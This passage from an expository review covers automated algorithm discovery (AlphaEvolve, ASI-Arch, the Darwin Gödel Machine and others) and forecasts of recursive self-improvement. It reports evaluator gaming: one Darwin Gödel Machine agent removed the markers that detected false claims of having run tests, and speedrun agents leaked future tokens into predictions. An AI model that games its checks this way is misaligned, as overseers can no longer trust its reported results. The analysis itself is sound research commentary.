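Here c and m are the shares of the machine's free processing capacity and free memory that the job would use. The score is −3 if the job would use half of each, and about −10.1 if it would use 90% of the processing capacity and 10% of the memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, so the formula avoids filling up one resource while leaving the other unused. Google tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it across all its data centers, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The engineers preferred it to a trained neural network partly because they could read it.

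AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel for running a transformer by 32% and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future Google chip. The circuit change was a modest achievement, because Google's ordinary design software caught the same inefficiency later in the process.

These results pass two of the four tests, because the baselines were production code that experts had already worked on and Google adopted the replacements. They are therefore stronger evidence than most benchmark comparisons in this field, although Google was judging its own product.

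Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, lists many more uses. Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve when designing its chips. A search for cache policies, which decide what data to keep in fast memory, took two days instead of the months people had previously needed. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality. Google DeepMind chose which successes to list and gave little information about the baselines. The contrast between Klarna's doubling and Gemini's 1% suggests that the gains depend heavily on how well people had already optimized the code.

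Outsiders can use the system too. In December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for customers of Google's cloud service.

### Computer systems and games

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of search on 11 problems in computer systems research. They mainly used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. Each search took at most 12 hours and cost no more than $20, not counting the hours or days the researchers spent setting up the problem.

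One problem was to finish a computing job by a deadline using cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at any moment. When the job is behind schedule, the best published policy, from an award-winning 2024 paper, takes any cheap machine it can get, even one that will become unavailable before the job makes progress. The search started from a simpler policy in the same paper and found one that tracks recent availability and waits if the machines look unreliable and there is time to spare. This increased the savings by 7% on average. The final test included the examples that had guided the search, so the comparison was not completely clean.

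Another problem was to spread the parts of a mixture-of-experts model evenly across chips. DeepSeek's public code took 540 milliseconds, and an unpublished program from a leading AI company took 19.6. The search found a program that Cheng and colleagues report as 5 times faster than the unpublished one in their text, but 2 times faster in their summary of results. Another search only matched the published method for its problem, and a search for a way to compress model weights ended with perplexity 14.2% worse than the baseline.

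Cheng and colleagues also asked 31 doctoral students how they spend their time. Designing algorithms and evaluating them, the two stages these searches automate, took about 42% of that time. Automating both completely would make a typical project about 1.7 times as fast.

Learning algorithms for games provide a closer comparison with human-designed learning methods. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a family of methods for games with hidden information, such as poker. A CFR program plays against itself many times. For each action, it keeps a running total of regret, which measures how much better it would have done by choosing that action. It then plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. If betting, calling and folding have regrets of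 3, 1 and −2, it bets 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. Its final strategy is the average of its strategies over many rounds.

The search started from CFR+, a human-designed algorithm, and the language model could rewrite how the program accumulates regret, turns it into actions and averages the results. The evaluator ran each program on four small games and measured exploitability, which is how much players could gain by switching to the best reply to the others' strategies. Against seven human-designed algorithms, the best program, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games and was in the top three on the rest. The 18 games include the four used in the search.

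Much of VAD-CFR turned out to be unnecessary. It is named for a mechanism that tracks volatility, or how much the regrets fluctuate. Removing this mechanism made exploitability about 7 times higher on the four training games but only about 7% higher on the others. This is the same meta-overfitting that Chen and colleagues observed in the Lion search. By contrast, removing a simple rule that leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average raised exploitability on new games about a hundredfold. Every run lasted 1,000 rounds, so the best cutoff for longer runs may differ.

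The researchers then reduced the program to its three most important ideas. The shorter version was about 6 times worse on the training games, but its exploitability on new games was about 24% lower. As with Lion, the most useful algorithm came only after people simplified what the search produced. VAD-CFR beat strong published methods, though its inventors ran the comparison and the games were small enough to solve exactly.

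### ASI-Arch

In July 2025 a group based mainly in Shanghai announced an "AlphaGo moment" for neural network design. They called their system, ASI-Arch, the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. Critics found the claims absurdly boastful and described the system as a narrow architecture search that needs a lot of compute. The revised paper, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has a plainer title and gives enough detail to judge the results.

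ASI-Arch searches for better forms of linear attention. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation in ordinary attention but only doubles it in linear attention. One language-model agent proposes a design and writes the code, another fixes errors and runs the training, and a third analyses the results. The first agent can consult about 150 notes drawn from around 100 papers by human researchers. The system tried 1,773 designs in models with 20 million weights, tested about 150 of the best in models with 340 million, and rated 105 as state of the art. The project used about 20,000 GPU-hours (830 GPU-days), less than half of what NASNet's search used.

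The team trained five of the designs with 1.3 billion weights each. The best averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, against 51.04% for DeltaNet, the human design the search started from, and 51.38% for Mamba2, another human design. The paper correctly describes the best design's gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, but its lead over Mamba2 is only 0.63 percentage points. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored lower than the original, at 50.46%, so small differences in this average are probably not very meaningful. On the six tests that the search had not used, the five designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.29 points.

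The new designs also trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so with equal computing time DeltaNet could have trained on more. ASI-Arch therefore has not yet beaten a human-designed baseline given equal resources.

Xu and colleagues also cite the steady growth in the number of successful designs as evidence that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. But that number would grow steadily even if the search never improved, as long as each attempt had the same chance of passing a fixed threshold. The threshold was also fairly low, since 1,350 of the 1,773 small models passed the first round.

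Few of the system's ideas were original. A language model traced each component of the designs to its source and attributed 51.7% to human papers, 38.2% to lessons from earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Original ideas made up only 6.6% of the components in the 105 best designs. These percentages depend on the model's judgment, but they are consistent with the designs, which mostly combine known ingredients such as gates and convolutions. The evidence that the search found something general is stronger. When the system applied lessons from its best designs to three other families of models, all three improved, one by 2.05 points.

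### Making language models train faster

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a minimal version of this kind of search. A coding agent edits a training program, trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU, and checks the error on held-out text. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else. The search keeps only the current best program rather than a population of programs.

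Karpathy ran the agent for about two days on training code that he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. When he applied those to a larger model, the time needed to match GPT-2's performance fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a saving of 11%. This was a gain over a serious human baseline, but many of the changes were adjustments to settings or fixes for oversights, which a careful engineer would recognize as ordinary work.

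*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a similar task, taken from a "speedrun" in which programmers compete to train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible. The starting code took 35.9 minutes. After ten rounds of 80 ideas each, the agents' best program took 19.7 minutes. The best human entry, as of December 2025, took 2.1 minutes.

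That gap exaggerates the difference in skill. Many people had improved the human record over a long period, while the agents had ten rounds and aimed for the lowest error in 25 minutes, not the shortest time. Still, the agents' 45% saving over the starting code would look like a major advance without the human record, which was more than nine times faster than their result.

The agents did better on a second task, which was to improve the GRPO rule for teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. They raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, while the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. This is effectively a tie, because the search chose its winner from 500 ideas using the same problems that determined the final score. The winning method was GRPO without clipping, a simpler and older form of the rule, with carefully tuned settings.

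The choice of language model also mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding improvements over the ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon stopped making much progress. Much stronger models have come out since, so the results probably understate what the same search could do today.

### Do the evolutionary loops help?

A good result from such a system could come from the evolutionary search or from asking a capable model many times. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with two simple methods. The first asks the model for many independent solutions and keeps the best. The second shows the model a random sample of earlier programs that ran without errors and asks for new ones. It doesn't favor programs with high scores, so the model sees earlier work without the selection that defines evolution.

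They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second method did so on six. On ten difficult scheduling and planning problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods won eight times. The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have decided some of the results, but there is little sign that ShinkaEvolve's greater complexity helped.

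AlphaEvolve is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues could only compare their scores with its published ones. The second method matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems. On one of the other five, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres in 11 dimensions to touch a central one, while neither simple method got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the difference doesn't show that its search procedure is better.

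Evolution did better in other experiments. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same initial program every time instead of its own best work, results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. Si and colleagues had GPT-5 propose 240 ideas for the speedrun, either independently or in three rounds with feedback, and the ideas proposed with feedback were better from the second round on.

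These findings conflict less than they appear to. Both experiments that favour evolution compared it with independent attempts. Gideoni's second method also shows the model earlier programs, and it usually did better than independent sampling. The evidence therefore suggests that seeing earlier attempts often helps, but it is much less clear that elaborate rules for choosing among them add anything. Some systems do outperform others under equal conditions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. ASI-Arch, a system built specifically to design networks, produced valid designs in 37.4% of its attempts, against 8.3% for OpenEvolve with the same language model.

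### How much do people contribute?

The human-written problem statement can matter more than the search procedure. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for packing 26 circles into a square include advice such as putting larger circles near the center and using a particular optimization library. The system found its best published packing in all three runs with these instructions, but in only one of three runs with a bare description of the problem. Three runs are too few to estimate the effect precisely, but different instructions could easily make one system look better than another.

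The mathematical formulation made an even clearer difference. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, the previous record was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search could consider a wider class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. This human reformulation improved the result about 20 times as much as the original search had.

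Experienced users of AlphaEvolve also report that its success can depend on how people set up the search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which covers 67 problems, notes that a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem can determine whether a search succeeds or gets stuck. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The few dollars spent on a search can therefore be a small part of the total cost once the experts' time is included.

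### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for improvements to the agent that carries out the search. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

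The search modifies a coding agent's scaffold, the ordinary code that surrounds a language model. The scaffold determines what instructions the model receives, how the model reads and edits files, and what happens when an attempt fails. An archive holds all the working agents found so far. In each cycle, the software picks one of them and shows it records of tasks it has failed. The agent proposes a change to its own scaffold and writes the code, and the evaluator tests the new version on programming problems. Because weaker agents stay in the archive, a change that doesn't help immediately can still lead to a better agent later.

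The share of problems the agent solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts before choosing one. The search did worse without the archive. It also did worse when the same agent wrote the changes throughout, so there was some real self-improvement, since better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents.

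However, the Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its underlying language model, which supplies most of its ability. Newer models soon passed 50% on SWE-bench with simple human-written scaffolds. In this respect, the Darwin Gödel Machine resembles EURISKO, which could rewrite its heuristics but got little benefit from rewriting its main control procedure. Like EURISKO, it also had a problem with cheating. When the researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect such claims.

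Scaffold search also looks weaker beside simple alternatives. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two other methods of designing scaffolds for AIME problems. All the selected scaffolds did worse on new problems than a majority vote, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. Each scaffold's score during the search came from only about 100 answers, so the searches tended to pick scaffolds that had scored well by luck. When the researchers retested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing one, even independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

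Changing the model itself is harder. Si and colleagues trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to propose research ideas, using the results of experiments as the reward. Its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because it increasingly proposed a few simple changes that were easy to implement. A better average matters less in research, where one excellent idea is usually worth more than many decent ones.

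### Where the evaluator sets the limit

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. This limitation explains much about which of the four tests these systems pass. AlphaEvolve's kernel and scheduling rules beat expert code and were adopted, and its mathematical constructions set records. In each case, the evaluator could measure what people actually wanted or simulate it accurately. No search for new network designs or training methods has passed as many tests.

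Methods for training large models are harder to evaluate because the search has to rely on proxy tasks. ASI-Arch explored with models 65 times smaller than those in its final test, and even the final models were tiny by current standards. A language model can propose better candidates than random mutation can, but it doesn't make small experiments more informative about large ones.

Stronger models are also better at finding mistakes in an evaluator. While Si and colleagues were developing their speedrun task, the models repeatedly changed the attention mechanism in ways that leaked information about future words into the predictions. A language model that can see the next word predicts it easily, so its error falls even though the model has not improved. The researchers then fixed the evaluation settings and made the trained model predict one word at a time.

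ASI-Arch guards against the same leak by checking the code and automatically rejecting any design whose training error is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. The cutoff is sensible because a gain that large is almost always a bug, but it would also reject a genuine breakthrough of that size.

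## What the successful searches have in common

The table compares the main cases. For EURISKO, AmoebaNet-A, DQNReg and ASI-Arch, the computing time for one evaluation is an average, calculated by dividing the search's total computing time by the number of candidates.

| Case | Starting point | Building blocks | One evaluation | From search task to real task | Tests passed | Human work afterwards |
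|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO's fleets | a reasonable human fleet | 146 hand-entered game concepts | 8 minutes | same rules | win over human players | none, but daily editing during the search |
| Operon's formulas | random formulas | arithmetic and simple functions | one fit to a small table | same data | win over tuned baselines | none |
| AmoebaNet-A | random cells | layers from published networks | 4 GPU-hours | tiny images to ImageNet | record | enlarging the network |
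| AutoML-Zero | empty program | 65 basic operations | 0.1 milliseconds at best | shrunken images to full-size ones | rediscovery; win over a modest network | repair, simplification, retuning |
| AutoNumerics-Zero | empty program | four arithmetic operations | direct measurement of error | same function | win over earlier formulas | proof of the error bound |
| Lion | AdamW | 45 functions | up to 20 minutes on one chip | over 10,000 times larger | record; adoption | simplification |
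| DQNReg | DQN | arithmetic up to whole networks | 1 processor-hour | toy tasks to Atari | win on small tasks | almost none |
| DiscoRL | random weights | a neural network | no separate candidates; 2,560 chip-days in all | Atari itself, then new games | record | none |
| auto-sklearn | pipelines that suited similar tables | human-written methods | training one pipeline | same data | adoption, as a tool | none |
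| AlphaEvolve's kernel rule | human-written program | any code | timing on a real chip | new matrix shapes | win; adoption | none reported |
| VAD-CFR | CFR+ | any code | 1,000 rounds of four small games | other small games | win over published methods | cutting it to three ideas |
| ASI-Arch | DeltaNet | any code, plus notes on human papers | 11 GPU-hours | models 65 times larger | none clearly | retraining at larger scale |

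### Evaluators that measure the real goal

The clearest wins came from searches whose evaluator measured almost exactly what people wanted. AlphaEvolve timed each kernel rule on the kind of chip that would run it, and AutoNumerics-Zero measured each formula's error directly. Lion is the main exception, since it set a record even though its search evaluated candidates on tiny proxy tasks. Chen and colleagues partly compensated by testing candidates on larger tasks before choosing one, but others who tested Lion on language models did not reproduce its advantage.

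Low compute use seems to matter less. AutoML-Zero's evaluations took far less compute than those of any other search for a learning method, and its best program beat only a modest network. DiscoRL used an extremely large amount of compute and set a record.

Gaspard's experiment with random games used about 1/150 as much experience as DiscoRL's first version. On three groups of those games, the resulting rule closed between 88% and 98% of the gap between random play and DQN, but on the human-designed Lunar Lander task it scored 47 and DQN scored 188. The random games took little compute but were apparently a poor substitute for the tasks people care about, although more training might have helped.

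An evaluator can also mislead because it uses too few examples. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes using evolutionary search to find ways to combine small language models that write and repair code. The evaluator used samples of 25 problems. The best design from one search solved 22 of them, and the best from another solved 21, but the second did slightly better on the full set of 164. Even so, its success rate fell from 84% on the sample to 65% on the full set. With 25 problems, chance typically moves a score by one or two, so a one-problem difference could not show which design was better.

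### Starting from something that works

Seven of the twelve searches started from a working design, usually to save compute, and AmoebaNet-A's started in a space where random designs already worked. Co-Reyes and colleagues put DQN into the starting population partly to limit the compute their search needed, and they report that the search consistently produced DQNReg and DQNClipped from that start.

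The disadvantage is that the search tends to stay near its starting point. In *CliffSearch* (2026), language models looked for better optimizers, starting from Muon, Adam and AdamW. One of the four runs stayed centered on Muon throughout, though it lasted only three generations and so had little time to move away. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), language models evolved reinforcement learning algorithms for simulated robots and other control tasks. Several of the best programs added a new term to a human-designed rule, then reduced the term's weight to zero during training, so by the end the agents were learning with exactly the human rule.

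A better starting program does not always produce a better result. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a follow-up to the computer systems experiments by Cheng and colleagues, again tested the problem of meeting a deadline with unreliable cloud machines. The search did better when it started from a simple greedy policy than from a stronger published one, which seems to have restricted it to small refinements. On another problem, the search got stuck when it started from a very crude program. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends starting from three to five different programs.

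AutoNumerics-Zero and DiscoRL both succeeded without a warm start, probably for different reasons. AutoNumerics-Zero's formula for 2^x needs only ten operations, and its evaluator could detect even a slight improvement in accuracy. DiscoRL had meta-gradients to direct its search. Random mutation lacks that direction, so it benefits much more from a good starting point.

### Changing one part of a human-designed system

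Most of these searches changed a single component. *RLDISCOVER* shows how much the surrounding code can limit a search. Its programs have separate slots for parts such as exploration and the policy loss, which trains an agent's choice of actions directly. DQN has no policy loss, so code in that slot never runs. Only three slots affect a DQN agent, and the best programs used all three.

The disappointing searches, like the successful ones, had a warm start and changed only a small component. The Evolved Transformer and ASI-Arch each started from a good human design and changed only the network's architecture. These two features reflect how researchers usually set up a search more than they explain why some searches work.

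The successful searches differ more from the failures in how they evaluated candidates. The Evolved Transformer's search scored candidates on translation quality, a narrow test for a general architecture, and ASI-Arch's search evaluated them using very small models. Still, twelve cases chosen for their prominence cannot establish a rule, especially since researchers rarely publish searches that found nothing.

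EURISKO, AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL are exceptions to the pattern of changing one small part. EURISKO designed entire fleets. AutoML-Zero searched for a whole learning algorithm, though with less impressive results. DiscoRL replaced most of a learning rule and set a record, but within agents that people had designed.

### How much design did the search supply?

Steven Byrnes (2021) wrote in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm directly rather than through automated search. A reader objected that the evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues had invented temporal-difference learning. Byrnes replied by estimating how much of the final algorithm the search had chosen.

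Byrnes measured this in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so n bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ possibilities. He argued that running the best algorithm from that project would probably take many thousands of lines of human-written code to store past experience, pick actions, and train the network by gradient descent. You would then add the loss function, which he estimated contains at most 104 bits, as much as 13 characters of plain text.

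Byrnes also thought the rediscovery was unsurprising, because the researchers had deliberately made their search language able to express existing algorithms. He called such searches "great stuff" but argued that people had done most of the design.

He was unsure of the figure and did not show his working, and 104 bits looks too low for a maximum. Co-Reyes and colleagues list 26 operations and allow 20 in a program. Choosing the operations alone could take 20 × log₂ 26, or 94 bits, which leaves only ten bits for choosing all their inputs. But the part of DQNReg that the search added to DQN is much smaller. It has two operations, which take about 9 bits to choose. They have three inputs between them, which take another 12 bits if each comes from 16 available values. So the search added around 21 bits to the human design.

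A similar count for the Lion project uses the formula for the number of possible programs. With eight statements, 45 functions, five variables and two arguments per function, the number of bits is:

8 × log₂ 45 + 16 × log₂ 5 ≈ 44 + 37 = 81

This also overstates what the search added, because it started from AdamW. In Chen and colleagues' published code, the core of the evolved program is still AdamW's two running averages, a squaring, a square root and a division. The main difference is that five of their inputs come from different variables. Specifying which input to change takes about 4 bits and specifying its new value takes 2.3, so the five changes take roughly 32 bits. Moving one statement takes a few more. A three-digit constant adds about ten bits, but the researchers rounded the important constants without apparent harm, so most of that precision was unnecessary.

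### Why bits are an imperfect measure

A search can contribute little to a design even when its search space is large. NASNet's space of around 10^36 pairs of cells corresponds to 120 bits, more than the 81 for Lion's. Yet Li and Talwalkar got close to ENAS by picking the best of about 700 random networks, a choice that takes less than 10 bits.

The rarity of good programs is a more informative measure of how much of the design a search did. Real and colleagues found that for some very simple tasks, only about one random program in 10^12 was good enough, which corresponds to 40 bits. By this measure, AutoML-Zero did far more of the design on a toy problem than architecture search did on a serious one.

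Neither count measures importance. Muon's central formula fits on one line, so it contains few bits, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls Muon the first serious challenger to AdamW and reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 adopted it. The formula would be just as useful if a search had found it. Much of the human-written code in a learning system, by contrast, is routine, and a programmer could write it in many equally good ways. Byrnes's comparison of 104 bits with thousands of lines therefore exaggerates how little the search contributed, although his main point still holds because the human code also contains essential ideas.

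DiscoRL is harder to fit into this argument. Even a network with 1,000 weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16,000 bits. Many settings of the weights may work equally well, so training did not have to determine all those bits, but it probably determined far more than 104. Byrnes wrote in 2021 that no attempt to learn a learning algorithm from scratch had led to state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL has since achieved such results on Atari, although people still designed its agents and the method that trained it.

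### Knowledge that comes with a language model

Counting bits is also misleading when a language model writes the candidates. Suppose a useful edit would take 30 bits to specify among random mutations, but a language model generates it one time in eight. Selecting it then takes only 3 bits, and the other 27 come from the model's training on human code. The final program is the same either way, so counting its bits doesn't measure how much the search contributed.

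All five changes to the policy loss in *RLDISCOVER* built on PPO's clipping and added a penalty or limit on how far the agent's behavior could change in one update. Human researchers had long used both ideas.

A language model's knowledge helps, but how the search uses it matters too. *ELMER* (2026) compares searches with the same number of evaluations. When a trained language model described each change in words, the resulting programs averaged 0.448 on new data, against 0.353 for random edits to the code's structure. When a matching model wrote code directly, the average was 0.302, lower than for random edits.

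Selection and feedback can also produce better programs than the model does on its own. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes searches for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each run was limited to 64 proposals from the same small language model. Independent proposals improved little after the first few, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving. Choosing the best of 64 independent proposals adds at most 6 bits of information, but feedback lets later proposals build on earlier ones. Gideoni and colleagues found less benefit from elaborate evolution, perhaps because they used stronger models whose first attempts were already good.

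People also contribute knowledge before the search begins, when they set up the problem. Gideoni and colleagues call such searches "confined" because the search could in theory produce any program, but people formulate the problem.

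## What the record implies for forecasts of recursive self-improvement

Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from the history of program search. Some expect people to design the decisive learning methods, because computers have found few important ones so far. Others expect search to overtake human designers as computing power grows. Economic models of whether AI software would improve faster and faster once AI systems did the research don't specify which method those systems would use.

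### Will people design the decisive algorithm?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes described two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can come to understand almost any subject, might arise. In one, an automated search finds the learning algorithm, much as evolution found the human brain, and the programmers have no idea how it works. In the other, engineers work out how such an algorithm should operate and write it themselves. Byrnes expected the second, partly because every well-known learning algorithm had come about that way.

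Byrnes also expected the pattern to continue because, he argued, automated design suits algorithms that take so little compute that they can be run millions of times, and that are too complicated for anyone to write by hand. An image classifier fits both conditions, because it runs in milliseconds and has to capture what trucks look like from every angle. A learning algorithm fits neither, because it may run for weeks on a supercomputer and works by simple principles such as gradient descent. Byrnes added that an algorithm found by blind search would probably run much more slowly than a human-designed one, perhaps by orders of magnitude. For example, if a network had learned to sort lists by multiplying matrices, nobody would know to replace that part with ordinary sorting code.

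One reader replied that machine learning differs from other engineering because it already relies on training, which is an enormous automated search. The reader argued that trained models had improved massively while the algorithms that train them had changed little. Byrnes answered that people had made important changes to those algorithms too, including the transformer. The reader also doubted the speed penalty, and expected that a single well-chosen design could run almost any useful algorithm with a slowdown of far less than tenfold compared with specialized code.

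The same reader agreed that progress in learning to learn had been weak, and estimated that producing AGI entirely by search might therefore take 10^33 operations instead of 10^28. The reader called this 100,000-fold increase a modest update to the forecast because training compute has grown so fast. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, put the largest training runs of the time at close to 10^26 operations and their growth at about fourfold a year. At that rate, runs would reach 10^28 operations after about three years and 10^33 after nearly twelve. On these numbers, the weak record is a reason to expect a delay of about eight years, though compute may not keep growing that fast.

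Another dispute concerned what counts as a learning algorithm. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could read an article and then answer questions about it without any change to its weights. Gradient descent had produced this ability without anyone programming it. Byrnes accepted that this was learning of a sort, but thought AGI would also need some way to keep updating itself as it worked.

Later discoveries have weakened Byrnes's premise that people design learning algorithms. Training produced the learning procedures of TabPFN and DiscoRL, and an automated search found Lion, though Lion is similar to AdamW. But people designed the transformer, AdamW, Muon, PPO and GRPO, so the premise has held for most of the methods used in leading language models.

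The bigger problem for his forecast is that he considered only two kinds of designer, blind search and human engineers. His alternative to blind search was "the usual engineering approach", in which people study the principles, use whatever tools are available and test hypotheses by trial and error. A language-model agent that reads papers, proposes a change and writes ordinary code follows that approach. The history of learning algorithms is good evidence that engineering works better than blind search, but it provides little evidence about whether the engineers have to be human.

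### EURISKO and "foom"

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which Yudkowsky called "foom". EURISKO was a difficult case for his view because it could edit its own heuristics but still ran out of useful edits.

Yudkowsky did not find EURISKO's failure surprising. EURISKO changed itself by following simple rules and seeing what worked, and it had nothing like a human programmer's ability to redesign a program. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out or grows depending on how many further reactions each one sets off. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, one initial improvement produces ten in total and the process stops. If each leads to 1.1 more, the process continues until something else limits it. On this view, EURISKO was below the threshold of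 one, so its failure is not evidence about a system above that threshold.

After EURISKO, Lenat began Cyc in 1984, a project to enter a vast amount of everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought programs like EURISKO lacked knowledge. Hanson agreed, and argued from this that a system which needs a great deal of knowledge is unlikely to get far ahead quickly because of one clever design.

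The success of language models partly supports both men's views. Knowledge mattered enormously, as Hanson expected, but models acquired it by training on text, using a fairly simple and general design. EURISKO can't settle the argument, because a system would have stalled if it was below Yudkowsky's threshold or if it knew too little. Lenat also edited EURISKO daily, so it is hard to know how much of its improvement was self-improvement.

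### Betting on computing power

The computer scientist Jeff Clune made the most direct case for search in 2019, when he proposed "AI-generating algorithms". He wanted to automate the design of networks and learning rules, and the creation of environments to learn in. His main historical argument was that learned components keep replacing hand-designed ones. For example, researchers wrote rules for detecting edges and corners in images until trained networks did it better. Evolution also shows that a search can produce general intelligence, though this took billions of years and a whole planet.

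Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the essay *The Bitter Lesson* the same year. He argued that general methods that use growing computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. His examples included chess and Go.

A commenter accused Byrnes of ignoring Sutton's lesson. Byrnes replied that Sutton's advice was to stop hand-coding facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, and to write algorithms that learn them. People had written every learning algorithm that Sutton praised. Byrnes asked whether the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer should count as a step in the wrong direction. His reading of the essay seems better, since human-designed training methods have gained the most from growing compute.

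The record on Clune's three goals is mixed. Architecture search mostly refined good human designs. The search for learning rules has gone better, because of DiscoRL. Automatic creation of environments is the least developed of the three in these projects, since people made the environments that DiscoRL learned from, and Gaspard's random games were a poor substitute for them.

Eth and Davidson point out that the bitter lesson may depend on how fast computing power grows relative to the number of researchers. For decades, computing power grew much faster, which favoured methods that use a lot of compute and little human effort. If AI systems could do research, the supply of researchers might grow much faster than the supply of chips, and carefully designed methods could become more competitive. So the lesson is least reliable in the situation that forecasts of recursive self-improvement are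 about.

*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that Clune gives self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. Clune thinks solutions to all the obstacles already exist and need only refinement, and he compares the field to image generation a decade ago. He has a financial interest in the question because he works at Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that has raised more than $650 million.

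### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is implausible, partly because most of what people can do depends on their bodies, their tools and the knowledge their civilization has stored. A better brain alone, he argued, would soon run into the limits of its surroundings. This was a good objection to the idea of a program that rewrites itself in isolation. It has less force against language-model agents, which have absorbed much of that knowledge and use the same software tools as human researchers.

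Chollet also observed that self-improving systems already exist. Science, for example, produces instruments and ideas that help scientists do more science. By his account, it still advances at a roughly steady rate, even though it uses exponentially more people and money.

Whether that makes an intelligence explosion less likely depends on how we measure progress. Suppose researchers make one discovery a year, and each halves the compute needed for a task. The number of discoveries grows linearly (1, 2, 3, 4), while efficiency grows exponentially (2, 4, 8, 16). Science also has a weak feedback loop, because a discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists. But if a discovery halves the compute an automated AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Chollet was right that ideas get harder to find, but whether progress would accelerate depends on how quickly they get harder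 compared with how quickly the research workforce grows.

### When a feedback loop speeds up

Eth and Davidson make that comparison with a simple model. They assume that AI systems can do all of AI research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. The outcome depends on how many papers the next doubling takes:

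| | Papers for each doubling | Researchers | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder quickly | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Ideas get harder slowly | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the second case, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so the total time stays below 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, however many doublings occur. Physical limits would stop real software from doubling indefinitely. Eth and Davidson call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion and the slowing case a fizzle.

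Economists have a standard equation for this, from what they call the semi-endogenous growth model:

growth rate of software = R^a × S^−b

Here R is research effort and S is the level of software, measured so that doubling S doubles the research that AI systems can do on the same hardware. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R gives:

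growth rate of software ∝ S^(a − b)

So growth speeds up as software improves only if r = a/b is greater than 1.

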